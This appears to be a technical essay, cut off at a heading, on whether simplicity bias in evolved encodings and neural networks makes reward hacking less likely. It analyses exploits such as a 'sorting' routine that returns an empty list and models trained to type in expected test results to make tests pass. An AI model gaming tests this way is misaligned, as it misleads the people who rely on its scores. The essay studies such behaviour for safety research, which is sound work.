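# Simplicity bias in generative encodings and neural networks as a protection against reward hacking

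## The question and the terms it needs

Reward hacking occurs when an automatic search or machine learning system scores well on the objective as written but fails the task its designer intended. In one case, a programmer used a search algorithm to repair a buggy sorting routine. The algorithm tried many edited versions of the routine and scored each with an automatic test that checked whether the output list was in order. One version returned an empty list whatever the input. It passed the test without sorting anything, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recount the case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs and robots on computers.

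Evolutionary search with a generative encoding, which stores one description and uses it many times, tends to produce regular designs. Trained neural networks, by many accounts, lean towards simple functions. This bias towards simplicity should keep a system away from ways of cheating a reward if most of them are strange and fiddly. But if most are short and crude, like returning an empty list, which is close to the shortest thing a routine can do, the bias may make no difference or may lead the system straight to them.

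### Proxy rewards and exploits

A proxy reward is the quantity that the search optimises in place of the true objective. In the sorting case, the proxy reward is the test score and the true objective was a routine that sorts. People who work on evolutionary search usually call the proxy reward the fitness function. An exploit is a solution that scores well by reward hacking, such as the routine that returns an empty list. An intended solution scores well because it does what the designer wanted, as a properly repaired routine would.

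Other writers use slightly different definitions. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses that phrase for behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, separates flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment. For example, a test that accepts an empty list is a flawed reward, while a racing simulator that correctly rewards finishing first but lets cars drive through walls is a flawed environment. The definition of reward hacking above covers both kinds of flaw.

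Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal version. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Write P(π) for the proxy reward that a policy π collects on average, and T(π) for its true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ for which

P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

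A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that gives reward only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much to the owner.

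The sorting test is hackable too. A routine that sorts nine lists in ten correctly scores below the one that returns an empty list, even though any user would prefer the routine that mostly sorts. But hackability concerns what could happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable does not settle how well or badly a given policy does. It also does not settle how often a search will end in an exploit. A complete repair and the empty list both get full marks, so something about the search other than the score must determine which one it finds.

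### One leg description or four

One such factor is how a search stores its candidates. In evolutionary search, the genotype is the stored description that the algorithm copies and mutates. The phenotype is the design or behaviour built from it, and the fitness function scores the phenotype.

Suppose a robot has four legs, each described by six numbers: two segment lengths, a thickness, and how far, how fast and when the leg swings. In a direct encoding, each element of the genotype specifies one part of the phenotype independently. The robot's genotype would list all four legs separately, using twenty-four numbers. A mutation to one number might make the robot limp by lengthening the front left thigh and leaving the other three unchanged. In a generative encoding, the building process reuses the elements of the genotype for many parts of the phenotype. The robot's genotype would store six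 numbers once, with a fixed instruction to build that leg at every corner, so the same mutation would lengthen all four thighs.

The direct encoding can describe a robot with matching legs, but it seldom does so by chance. If each number can take ten values, there are 10²⁴ direct genotypes, and only 10⁶ of them have four identical legs, or one in 10¹⁸. Selection would have to bring each leg to the same shape separately. With the generative encoding, every genotype gives matching legs, whether those legs are good or bad.

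*On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) uses "indirect" for the same class of encodings, and defines regularity as the compressibility of the information that describes a structure. Regularity typically appears as symmetry or repeated parts. The paper's experiments use a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a generative encoding that computes each part of a design from that part's coordinates. To draw a picture, the CPPN takes the position of each pixel and returns a shade. The network combines functions such as the sine wave, which repeats, and the bell curve, which is symmetric, so it can easily produce repetition and symmetry.

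Neural networks have two levels comparable to genotype and phenotype. Training adjusts the weights, and the weights determine a function from inputs to outputs. The mapping from weights to functions is called the parameter-function map. The comparison is loose because most networks learn by following a gradient rather than by mutation and selection. But in both cases the search changes the first level while the score depends on the second, and many different genotypes or weight settings can produce the same result.

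### What counts as simple

Consider two strings of twenty-four digits:

011011011011011011011011

100110101110001011010001

The instruction "write 011 eight times" produces the upper string. The lower string has no obvious pattern, so the natural way to produce it is to copy it out. At this length, the instruction is only slightly shorter than the string it produces. At three thousand digits, the repetitive string still needs just a short instruction, while a patternless string needs about three thousand digits of description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so it is low for the long repetitive string and high for the patternless one.

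No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general, because none can always confirm that a shorter one does not exist. Compression gives an upper bound on that length. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the file size of a compressed network as such a bound. Other work measures how much a standard compression algorithm can shrink a table of the network's outputs.

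An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner or search prefer some solutions over others that score equally well. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) adds that this preference must be independent of the observed data. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward solutions with short descriptions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises the claim that, with the usual architectures and training methods, the probability of a neural network computing a given function falls roughly exponentially as the function's description gets longer.

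The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that any actual predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so any predictor can be said to have some simplicity bias. The claim is informative only if the measure of length is chosen independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. This matters for exploits because an intended solution can look simple to its designer and still be complex for the system that has to find it. The robot's four matching legs have a short description in the generative encoding, but in the direct encoding they take twenty-four numbers, as many as four legs that all differ. Similarly, an instruction such as "cross the room without knocking anything over" is short in English but very long as a list of joint angles.

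### Hard restrictions and soft biases

A hard restriction makes some solutions impossible to represent, while a soft bias only makes them less likely to be found. The encoding that uses one leg description four times is a hard restriction, because none of its genotypes produces a robot with one odd leg. If the designer adds optional corrections to the encoding, such as "as above, but the front left shin is longer", odd legs become possible. The restriction is then a soft bias, because mutation has to supply the extra elements that an odd leg requires.

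The same distinction applies in machine learning. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) classes parameter sharing, the use of one set of weights at many positions in a network, as a restriction. It recommends flexible models with soft encouragement toward simplicity instead. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) gives weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as a standard example of such encouragement.

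Wilson's running example is fitting a curve with a polynomial that has many terms, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …. A penalty is added to the polynomial's error on the data, equal to the sum of γʲwⱼ² over all terms j, with γ greater than 1. Each higher power is therefore penalized more heavily than the one before, for a coefficient of the same size. If the data lie on a straight line, countless settings of the coefficients fit every point, and the penalty selects the one with nothing above the x term. The polynomial can still represent wiggly curves, and it uses the higher terms if the data bend.

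The difference between a hard restriction and a soft bias matters for reward hacking because hackability is relative to a set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank every policy alike. Any finite set of policies, by contrast, allows at least one non-trivial unhackable pair. A hard restriction can therefore, in principle, make a hackable proxy unhackable by removing the policies that make it hackable, but it can also remove the intended solution. A soft bias removes no policies, so it leaves the proxy as hackable as before and can change only the chance of ending in an exploit. If the exploit scores higher than the intended solution, rather than tying with it, a soft bias may only delay the exploit's discovery.

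### Three candidate answers

Suppose the proxy reward for the four-legged robot is the distance its body travels in ten simulated seconds, the intended solution is walking, and the simulator has two faults. The first fault shoots the robot forward if its front left shin has one exact length and strikes the body at one exact angle, so exploiting it requires a leg unlike the other three. The second lets the robot slide along the floor if all its legs shake fast enough. This exploit requires four identical legs and takes less coordination than walking.

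One answer is that a simplicity bias protects against reward hacking because exploits are odd and intricate. On this view most faults, like the one with the odd shin, depend on quirks that the designer never noticed, and a solution that exploits a quirk has to carry a lot of exact detail. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make a related argument about language models. They argue that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp optima of the proxy reward, where a small change in the parameters lowers the score sharply, and they steer training towards flat optima, where such a change has little effect. Flatness differs from simplicity, though, and a crude exploit can be very flat. For example, if a routine begins by returning an empty list, editing the lines below has no effect. Ackermann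 and colleagues say they have not shown whether their method keeps training out of regions that are flat and wrong.

If simplicity bias protects against reward hacking, generative encodings should produce fewer exploits than direct encodings on the same task with the same proxy reward, and strengthening the bias should lower the exploit rate further. Exploits should also generally be less compressible than intended solutions.

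Simple models have a reputation for generalising well, which makes this answer seem more plausible than it should. Wilson sets out a bound under which a model's expected error on new data is at most its training error plus a term that grows with its compressed size. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) is more sceptical and argues that recent accounts of why networks generalise rely on the simplicity of individual models without a proof connecting it to generalisation. Even a perfect proof would only cover new data scored in the same way as the old, so it would not rule out the empty-list routine, which is very short and would pass every new test of order too.

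Another answer is that simplicity bias leads to simpler exploits without changing the amount of reward hacking. On this view, proxy rewards have so many faults, large and small, that a simple exploit is nearly always available. In the simulator, the generative encoding would lose the odd-shin exploit but find the shaking-legs one. Lehman and colleagues make a similar point when they write that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than achieving the desired outcome. Taken literally, though, their remark implies that a bias toward simplicity would increase reward hacking, because it would favour exploits over intended solutions.

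The neutral version predicts that reward hacking will be equally common with and without the bias, but that the exploits will visibly differ in kind. Generative encodings should produce short, regular exploits, while direct encodings should produce a mixture. Fixing the simplest fault should lead to the next simplest exploit rather than the intended solution.

The remaining answer is that the effect depends on whether the exploit or the intended solution is simpler in the given task. When the simulator has only the odd-shin fault, walking is the more regular solution and the generative encoding helps, but when it has only the shaking fault, the encoding does harm. Ordinary learning has a parallel, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* reports arguments that the simplicity bias of common networks suits image classification but is a poor match for tabular data.

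This answer predicts that if an experimenter keeps the learner fixed and changes the task so that the exploit becomes simpler than the intended solution, the bias should go from reducing exploits to increasing them. The opposite change should reverse the effect. A comparison on one task cannot test this prediction, and an average over many tasks can mislead because large effects in opposite directions may cancel and look like no effect on the rate of reward hacking. To tell these answers apart, a test must record for each task how long the exploit and the intended solution are in the learner's terms.

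## Theory: where the two biases come from

A learner converts a stored description into a design or a function, and which outputs have short descriptions depends on how it does this. In a generative encoding, a person designs the conversion to favour regular outputs. Neural networks also favour simple functions, but researchers disagree about which part of the network or its training is responsible. A mathematical limit on how often random descriptions can produce complex outputs is relevant to both cases.

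### How a CPPN makes symmetry and repetition

In an animal embryo, chemical gradients run along the main axes of the body, and a cell's place on those gradients shapes what it becomes. Stanley (2006), in *Exploiting Regularity Without Development*, proposed CPPNs to produce the same kinds of pattern without simulating growth. A CPPN represents each gradient as a function of position, and one function can feed into another, much as one stage of development builds on the last.

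Suppose a CPPN draws a square picture in which x runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and y from −1 at the bottom to 1 at the top. One of its nodes computes the bell curve, or Gaussian, g(x) = exp(−2x²), which gives 0.61 both for a pixel at x = −0.5 and for its mirror image at x = 0.5. If later nodes receive g(x) in place of x, their inputs are the same at both pixels, and so are their outputs. The left half of the picture therefore mirrors the right, however many nodes follow.

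Repetition works in a similar way. A node that computes sin(10y) repeats its output each time y rises by about 0.63, which happens about three times between the bottom of the picture and the top. The nodes after it receive the same inputs in each cycle, so they draw three matching bands. Each band is symmetric about its own peak. For segments with a distinct front and back, like those of an insect, Stanley suggests the remainder function y mod 1, which climbs steadily from 0 to 1 and then drops back to 0.

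Feeding one function into another gives richer patterns. For example, sin(20g(x)) draws stripes mirrored across the centre line. Adding a function that does not repeat to one that does gives what Gauci and Stanley (2010), in *Autonomous Evolution of Topographic Regularities in Artificial Neural Networks*, call repetition with variation. For instance, sin(10y) + 0.5y draws bands that get lighter towards the top.

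Evolution changes the network's weights and its wiring. Stanley uses the NEAT algorithm, which starts from networks with no intermediate nodes and adds nodes over the generations. Each new node gets a function picked at random from a fixed set that includes Gaussian and periodic functions, so a single mutation can add a symmetry to the whole picture. A mutation that changes the 10 in sin(10y) to 12 narrows every band.

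This bias is soft because the plain coordinates x and y are still inputs, and a connection from x to the output is enough to break the mirror symmetry. But a picture in which every pixel is unrelated to its neighbours would need an enormous CPPN, which the search is unlikely to build.

### How a rewriting grammar makes them

An L-system is a generative encoding that rewrites symbols. Biologists first used L-systems to model plant growth. The genotype is a starting symbol and a rule for replacing it. The system repeatedly applies the rule to every matching symbol at once.

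Let F mean "draw a line one unit forward", and let + and − mean a quarter turn to the left and to the right. Start with F and use the rule that replaces F with F+F−F. The first round gives F+F−F, a line with a kink in it. The second round replaces each of those three F's and gives

F+F−F+F+F−F−F+F−F,

which is three copies of the kinked line, with the middle copy turned on its side. Five rounds give 243 line segments from a rule of five symbols. The repetition comes from the rule acting everywhere at once, and the pattern looks alike at different scales because each round works on the result of the round before.

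If a mutation turns the rule into F+F+F, all the kinks change together. With only one rule, the pattern has to repeat, because every segment came from the same F. In a grammar with more symbols, a segment can differ from the rest if it has its own letter and rule.

### The simplicity-bias bound

The CPPN and the L-system are both maps from a stored description to an output. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, asked how often such a map gives each output when the input is random. They found that for many maps

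P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where P(x) is the fraction of inputs that give output x, and K̃(x) is the complexity of x as a compression algorithm estimates it. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. The probability that an output can reach falls exponentially as its complexity rises.

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* illustrates the bias towards simplicity with monkeys at typewriters. On a typewriter with M keys, a monkey produces any given string of 1,000 digits with probability 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. Now suppose a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program. A 21-character command can print "01" 500 times, so the chance of getting that 1,000-digit string rises to 1/M²¹. Strings with no short program don't become more likely in this way. The paper reports the same bias in how proteins cluster together and in polyominoes, which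 are shapes made of squares joined edge to edge. If the argument carries over to biology, symmetric structures are common partly because short genetic instructions are enough to build them, so mutation produces them more often even before natural selection acts.

The proof of the bound rests on the fact that anything frequent is easy to point to. Suppose someone already has the map f and the size n of its set of inputs. A short program can run every input through f, count how often each output appears, and give each output a code word, with the shortest code words going to the most frequent outputs. An output with probability P(x) gets a code word of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so an output that an eighth of the inputs produce needs about three bits. The code word and the short program together describe x completely, and the shortest description of x cannot be longer than that. Rearranging gives

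P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n) + O(1)),

where K(x|f,n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x for someone who already has f and n, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on x.

To get from this inequality to a usable formula, Dingle and colleagues drop the dependence on f and n and replace the true complexity with an estimate from compression. These steps need five conditions:

- The map must be simple, in that describing f and n takes far fewer bits than describing a typical output.
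- There must be many more inputs than outputs, or the probabilities have no room to differ.
- There must be many outputs.
- The map must be nonlinear, since a linear map favours no output over another.
- The outputs must not include many that look random but have short programs, such as the digits of π, because compression would misjudge them.

Even then, the usable formula is an approximation that needs empirical support, because the theory fixes the constants only for very complex outputs. Dingle and colleagues therefore tested it on a varied set of maps, including L-systems.

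| Map | Random input | Output | Share of outputs that takes half of the inputs | Slope a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | Sequence of 55 letters | Bonding pattern | Under 0.1% | 0.32 |
| Model of a daily biological rhythm | 15 parameters | Rises and falls of a concentration | 2% | 0.31 |
| Financial trading model | Random noise | 40 steps above or below a threshold | 0.6% | 0.60 |
| L-systems | Rewriting rule | Branching shape | 3% | 0.13 |
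| Random matrix | 32 binary digits | 32 binary digits | Under 0.1% | No simplicity bias |
| Repetitive matrix | 32 binary digits | 32 binary digits | Under 0.1% | Fitted to the data |

For the L-systems, the researchers took every valid rule of up to nine symbols drawn from F, + and −, and kept to shapes that branch without closing a loop. They turned each shape into binary digits by walking along its branches and noting each step up or down. Half of the rules produced only 3% of the shapes, and the likely shapes were simple. This is direct evidence that a generative encoding has the bias, though the encoding tested was tiny. Fewer than 30,000 such strings exist, far fewer than the grammars available to a search that evolves robots. CPPNs are not among the six maps, but they look like good candidates for the bias, since a short fixed procedure turns the network into a picture and many settings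 of the weights give pictures that look the same.

The slope a sets how fast the ceiling falls as estimated complexity increases. The ceiling halves every 7.7 units when a = 0.13 and every 1.7 units when a = 0.60. Dingle and colleagues show that a is roughly log₂ of the number of outputs, divided by the complexity of the most complex output. The ceiling therefore falls to about one divided by the number of outputs by the time it reaches the most complex output.

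The random matrix shows what happens when the map is not simple. Its 1,024 entries are random choices of +1 and −1. The map multiplies the input by the matrix and replaces each result with 1 or 0 according to its sign. Some outputs are far more common than others, but the common ones are no simpler, because which outputs are common depends on the matrix's random entries. The researchers then built matrices in which each row repeats the one above, shifted by one place, so that the first row determines the whole matrix. Simplicity bias appeared only when that first row was itself very simple. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* lists the conditions for the bias and notes that which systems will show it "has yet to be determined".

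### Why many simple outputs are rare

The bound sets only an upper limit on an output's probability, so a complex output must be rare, but a simple output can be common or rare. A universal computer, which can run any program, also has a lower limit. If x has a program of length K(x), a random string of bits starts with that program with probability 2^(−K(x)), so x must appear at least that often. A CPPN or a folding RNA molecule cannot run every program, so it may have no short way to produce an output that has a short description in general.

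*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) compares two folded shapes of short RNA molecules. Both are symmetric and have the same estimated complexity, but one is about 560 times as likely as the other. The rare shape contains several isolated single bonds, which are physically hard to form in RNA, so only a few specially ordered sequences fold into it.

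Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found simple but improbable outputs in essentially every map studied for simplicity bias. They ruled out too little sampling as the explanation, because such outputs also appear in the L-systems, for which the 2018 study ran every input. They also measured how often complexity alone correctly predicts which of two outputs is more probable, where guessing would be right half the time. For a finite state transducer, a very simple kind of computer, the prediction was right 79% of the time when random inputs produced the two outputs, but only 63% of the time when the two were picked from the full list of outputs with equal chances. For RNA, the figures were 78% and 71%.

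Random inputs do better because they rarely produce the improbable outputs. The 2019 paper limits the combined probability of all outputs at least Δ bits below the ceiling to at most about 2^(−Δ+1). For instance, outputs at least ten bits below it together come from at most about one input in 500, apart from an unknown constant. So the ceiling describes a typical random draw well, even though it gives little information about a particular output chosen in advance.

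An exploit is a particular output, and a search may not find it even if it is simple. The same is true of the intended solution. An encoding may readily produce four matching legs, which are simple, but hardly ever produce an equally simple pose. The number of simple and complex solutions also matters. If each complex solution is a thousand times less likely than each simple one, but there are a million complex solutions for every simple one, a random draw will usually be complex.

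### From weights to functions

A network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output has 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations. Its function is therefore a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists, about 3 × 10³⁸. Almost all of them are patternless, so a function drawn at random from the whole set would almost never be simple. Training starts from random weights instead, and the parameter-function map turns those weights into a function.

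*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applied the 2018 bound to the map from a network's weights to the function it computes, and argued that this map meets the conditions. A short procedure computes the map by reading a list of weights, placing them in a given architecture and evaluating the network on every input. The procedure's length hardly grows as the functions get more complex. There are vastly more settings of the weights than yes-or-no functions. The map is also nonlinear, and nobody expects a network with random weights to behave like a good random-number generator.

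A perceptron shows how many settings can produce the same simple function. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the sum reaches a threshold. A great many settings keep the sum below the threshold for every input, and all of them produce the function "always no". A function that outputs yes for an irregular handful of inputs needs the weights to balance in a particular way. The routine that returns an empty list for every input is also a constant function.

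In their 2019 paper, Dingle and colleagues found the bias in a perceptron with seven inputs, using coarse weights so that they could also measure the complexity of the weights. They also checked the limit on improbable outputs for eight maps, including the perceptron, a fully connected network with two layers, and the L-systems from the earlier study. In all eight, probability fell below the ceiling roughly as predicted. This is the closest thing to a common test of the two biases. Since then, *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* has listed deep neural networks among the systems that show simplicity bias, alongside RNA and models of financial markets.

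The random matrix map does not count against this, although it multiplies its input by a matrix and applies a threshold, as a layer of a simple network does. Its weights stay fixed while the input varies, whereas in the parameter-function map the weights vary and the output is the network's whole list of answers. A bias towards simple functions does not imply that a network with given weights will favour simple answers.

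### Architecture, activation function or gradient descent

The older explanation attributes the bias in trained networks to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights a little at a time using small random batches of data. According to the summary in *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), the random batches make each step noisy, the noise keeps training from settling in sharp optima, and the flatter regions where it does settle correspond to less complex functions.

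Work on untrained networks suggests that gradient descent is not the only source of simplicity bias, since random weights may already give mostly simple functions. Lee and colleagues measured this by setting a network's weights at random, feeding it a grid of 90,000 pairs of coordinates, and treating the outputs as a grey picture. They then split the picture into waves of different frequencies, counting it as simple if it was mostly slow changes and complex if it was mostly fast ones. Residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer unchanged, and layer normalisation, which keeps signals at a steady scale, each made the pictures simpler on average over 100 random settings. Using both had a larger effect than using either alone.

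*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the bias mainly to the activation function, the curve that each node applies to the sum of its inputs. The most common is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Teney and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that ReLUs are critical to the bias, and the 2025 paper describes a way to learn the curve. An inner loop trains a network with a fixed curve, and an outer loop reshapes the curve so that newly trained networks do better on data held back from training. The curve consists of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points, so it can be smooth, jagged or periodic.

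The results depended on the task. For sorting images into classes, a curve that started as a ReLU ended as a slightly smoothed ReLU, close to one already in wide use. When the network was instead trained to predict the class number of the same images as a quantity, so that a picture of a seven should give 7.0, the learned curves were more irregular, and the networks that used them were more accurate and computed more complex functions. Across more than 20 datasets, the cases where ReLUs did poorly were in areas where neural networks have long struggled.

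This is good evidence that the activation function shapes the bias of a trained network, because both sets of networks learned by gradient descent but had different activation functions. It does not show that gradient descent adds nothing, since every network in the comparison used it. For the measurements on untrained networks, Lee and colleagues assume, based on earlier studies, that a network that starts out simple also ends up simple. They measure at the start because trained networks are hard to compare in reinforcement learning, where the data shift as the policy changes and where most reward hacking of interest happens.

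The source of the bias affects how reliable it is. A bias that comes from the architecture is present for any proxy reward and any training method, including evolution. A bias that comes from the noise in gradient descent may weaken if the batch size or optimiser changes. Ackermann and colleagues' method, which steers training towards flat optima, affects only the bias that comes from training.

### Two kinds of simplicity

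To score a network, Lee and colleagues feed it coordinates and it outputs a shade, just as a CPPN does when it draws. Stanley notes that a CPPN and an ordinary neural network have virtually the same structure and differ only in their activation functions. According to Teney and colleagues, that difference matters most. A designer who gives a CPPN bell curves and sine waves is choosing its bias through its activation functions, just as the use of ReLUs sets the bias of a standard network.

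The two biases favour different patterns. A picture with one wave across it and a picture with fifty have descriptions that differ by one number, so both are simple in the compression sense, and a CPPN with a sine node can draw either. In the frequency sense, the picture with fifty waves is far more complex. Teney and colleagues use a related measure, total variation, which adds up the rises and falls of a function along a line. One full wave of amplitude 1 scores 4, and fifty score 200. They list repeating patterns among the things ReLU networks are biased against. Fast, regular repetition is therefore easy for many generative encodings and hard for a ReLU network. In the simulator with the shaking-legs fault, a CPPN that sets the timing of the legs could have a bias towards the exploit that a ReLU controller lacks.

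The two biases also apply to different objects. The bias of a generative encoding is towards regularity in the artefact, such as a body or a picture, while the bias of a network is towards simplicity in its function from inputs to outputs. An exploit is usually a behaviour, which also depends on the environment. For example, a controller that always pushes forward with full force computes one of the simplest possible functions, but in a detailed physics simulator the body it drives may tumble in a way that no short description captures. Standing still on a rolling deck is a simple behaviour, but it needs a controller that responds to every tilt.

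Some systems apply the two maps in sequence. Gauci and Stanley use HyperNEAT, in which a CPPN receives the coordinates of two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them. The CPPN is the genotype and the network's pattern of connections is the phenotype, so the encoding makes the connections regular. The network then computes a function that plays checkers. Regular connections may well make that function simpler, but neither the bound for the CPPN nor the bound for the parameter-function map guarantees it. Experiments are needed to determine whether such encodings perform better than direct ones.

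### Random draws and guided search

The bound applies to random inputs, but evolution and training also select, and selection can override the bias. Suppose a random genotype gives the intended solution once in a million draws and an exploit once in a billion, and both get full marks. A search that draws at random and stops at the first full score will end with the exploit in about one run in a thousand, because of the bias. If the exploit scores a little higher and the search makes ten billion draws before it stops, it will almost certainly find both solutions and keep the exploit, even though the map from genotypes to solutions is the same.

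*Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi, 2022) shows a similar effect in ordinary learning. The task was to predict which of 17 general shapes an RNA sequence of 100 letters would fold into. The learner started with a guess for how common each shape was, based only on the shape's complexity. These guesses had a correlation of 0.74 with the true frequencies. They improved accuracy substantially when there were very few training examples, but made no significant difference when there were many. Long training on a proxy reward is like having many examples, provided that the exploit and the intended solution earn different rewards. If they earn the same reward, more training adds no evidence to outweigh the starting preference.

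Real searches such as evolution make small changes to existing designs rather than drawing at random, so the relevant measure is the complexity of a new phenotype given the current one. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* extends the bound to this case. A step that keeps most of the current design can be likely even if the whole design is complex, and a late exploit may be a small edit to an elaborate working solution.

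The search procedure can add its own bias. Because NEAT adds nodes gradually, early solutions are simple for a reason unrelated to sines and bell curves. An experiment that compares CPPNs evolved by NEAT with a direct encoding evolved in another way changes both the encoding and the search procedure. A fair comparison has to start both populations with genomes of similar size and let the genomes grow.

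### The description language

The choice of description language hardly matters for very long outputs. A program in one general-purpose language runs in any other with a translator, so the two measures of length differ by at most the length of the translator. But Alaskandarani and Dingle point out that this difference can dominate for outputs of low complexity. For example, the routine that returns an empty list is so short that a translator could easily be much longer.

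In practice, the choice of representation can change how simple a pattern appears. In an extreme example from Dingle and colleagues (2022), a compression algorithm fails to compress a simple pattern that has been encrypted. Milder changes also matter. Stanley notes that a user can steer a CPPN by giving it extra coordinates besides x and y. If the distance from the centre is an input, a disc needs only one threshold, but with x and y alone the network must first build that distance out of other functions. In an example from neural networks, Teney and colleagues used the same images twice and changed only the form of the answer, and only one version suited the bias of ReLUs.

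This problem is most severe in fine-tuning, the further training of a network already trained on other data. A large language model first learns to predict text and may then be trained on a proxy reward. In the reward training, the starting weights are part of the map that turns an adjustment into a behaviour. Those weights hold a huge amount of information, so the map is no longer simple, and one of the five conditions fails. The inequality before the simplification still holds. Its term K(x|f,n) measures the complexity of x for someone who already has f, so it implies that behaviours that random adjustments often produce must be simple given the starting weights, though they need not be simple in absolute terms.

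This is an inference from the theorem, and it doesn't predict which adjustments reward training will make. It does imply that which behaviours have short descriptions depends on what the model has already learned. Answering in French takes a long description from scratch, but a very short one for a model that has learned French. A model trained on thousands of programs in which someone typed in the expected test results to make the tests pass may need only a small adjustment to do the same. One trained on as many careful repairs may need an equally small adjustment to repair the code.

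## Theory: when a preference for simplicity makes exploits less likely

Whether a simplicity bias favours exploits or intended solutions depends on how long their descriptions are, how many there are of each, and how much better the exploits score. A small model puts all of these on one scale. It is an illustration, and no real training run follows it exactly. Give every solution s the weight

w(s) = 2^(−K(s)) × exp(β × P(s)),

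where K(s) is the length in bits of the shortest description of s in the learner's terms, P(s) is its proxy reward, and β sets how strongly the search selects for reward. The chance that the search ends in s is w(s) divided by the total weight of all solutions. Each extra bit of description halves the weight. At β = 0 the reward has no effect and the search is a random draw, while at a very large β only the top scorers matter.

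Evolution and reinforcement learning both have idealised versions of this formula. In *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes*, the long-run distribution of genotypes is the distribution that mutation alone would produce, multiplied by exp(2NF), where N is the population size and F is fitness, so larger populations have a larger β. According to *Mount Fuji's stubby peak*, a formula of this kind holds in the limit where mutations are rare. For language models, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) considers training that rewards a model but penalises it for moving away from a reference model. Ideally, this training makes each output's probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times the exponential of its reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives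 the same form and notes that many practical algorithms only approximate it.

The illustration also assumes that the starting distribution is 2^(−K). The simplicity-bias bound supports this only for a typical random draw. For a fine-tuned language model, K has to measure description length given the earlier training.

### Two cases with a 60-bit intended solution

Suppose the intended solution takes 60 bits, and a single 20-bit exploit also gets full marks. The preference for simplicity gives the exploit about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times as much weight. For the two to have equal weight, β times the intended solution's reward advantage would have to be 40 × ln 2, or about 27.7. But both get full marks, so that advantage is zero, and increasing β doesn't change the ratio of their weights.

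If we replace the short exploit with 1,024 exploits of 80 bits each, each one weighs about a millionth as much as the intended solution. Together they weigh 2¹⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻⁷⁰, so the intended solution outweighs them by 1,024 to 1. A learner with no simplicity bias would give all 1,025 solutions the same starting weight, and the exploits would outweigh the intended solution by 1,024 to 1. The bias therefore shifts the odds toward the intended solution by a factor of about a million.

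If these long exploits also score higher than the intended solution, the protection weakens as selection gets stronger. They become as likely as the intended solution when β times their reward advantage reaches 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9. For an exploit that scores 1.00 where the intended solution scores 0.99, that happens at a β of about 690. The protection also weakens as the number of exploits grows. About a million exploits of 80 bits would together be as likely as the intended solution, even with no reward advantage.

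In general, N exploits of equal length outweigh one intended solution when

log₂N + βΔ/ln 2 > K(exploit) − K(intended),

where Δ is the exploits' advantage in proxy reward. The right-hand side is the extra detail that an exploit needs, in bits. If the number of exploits doubles with every added bit of length, the growing number exactly cancels the penalty on length.

The model also predicts the effect of strengthening the bias. If 2^(−sK) replaces 2^(−K), s sets the strength of the bias, and s = 0 means no bias. When all solutions score the same, the odds in favour of the 1,024 long exploits are 2^(10−20s), which is 1,024 to 1 at s = 0, even at s = 0.5 and 1 to 1,024 at s = 1. The odds in favour of the single short exploit are 2^(40s), which is even at s = 0 and rises with s. Strengthening the bias therefore lowers the exploit rate in the task with long exploits and raises it in the task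 with the short one.

### Three programs that pass a sorting test

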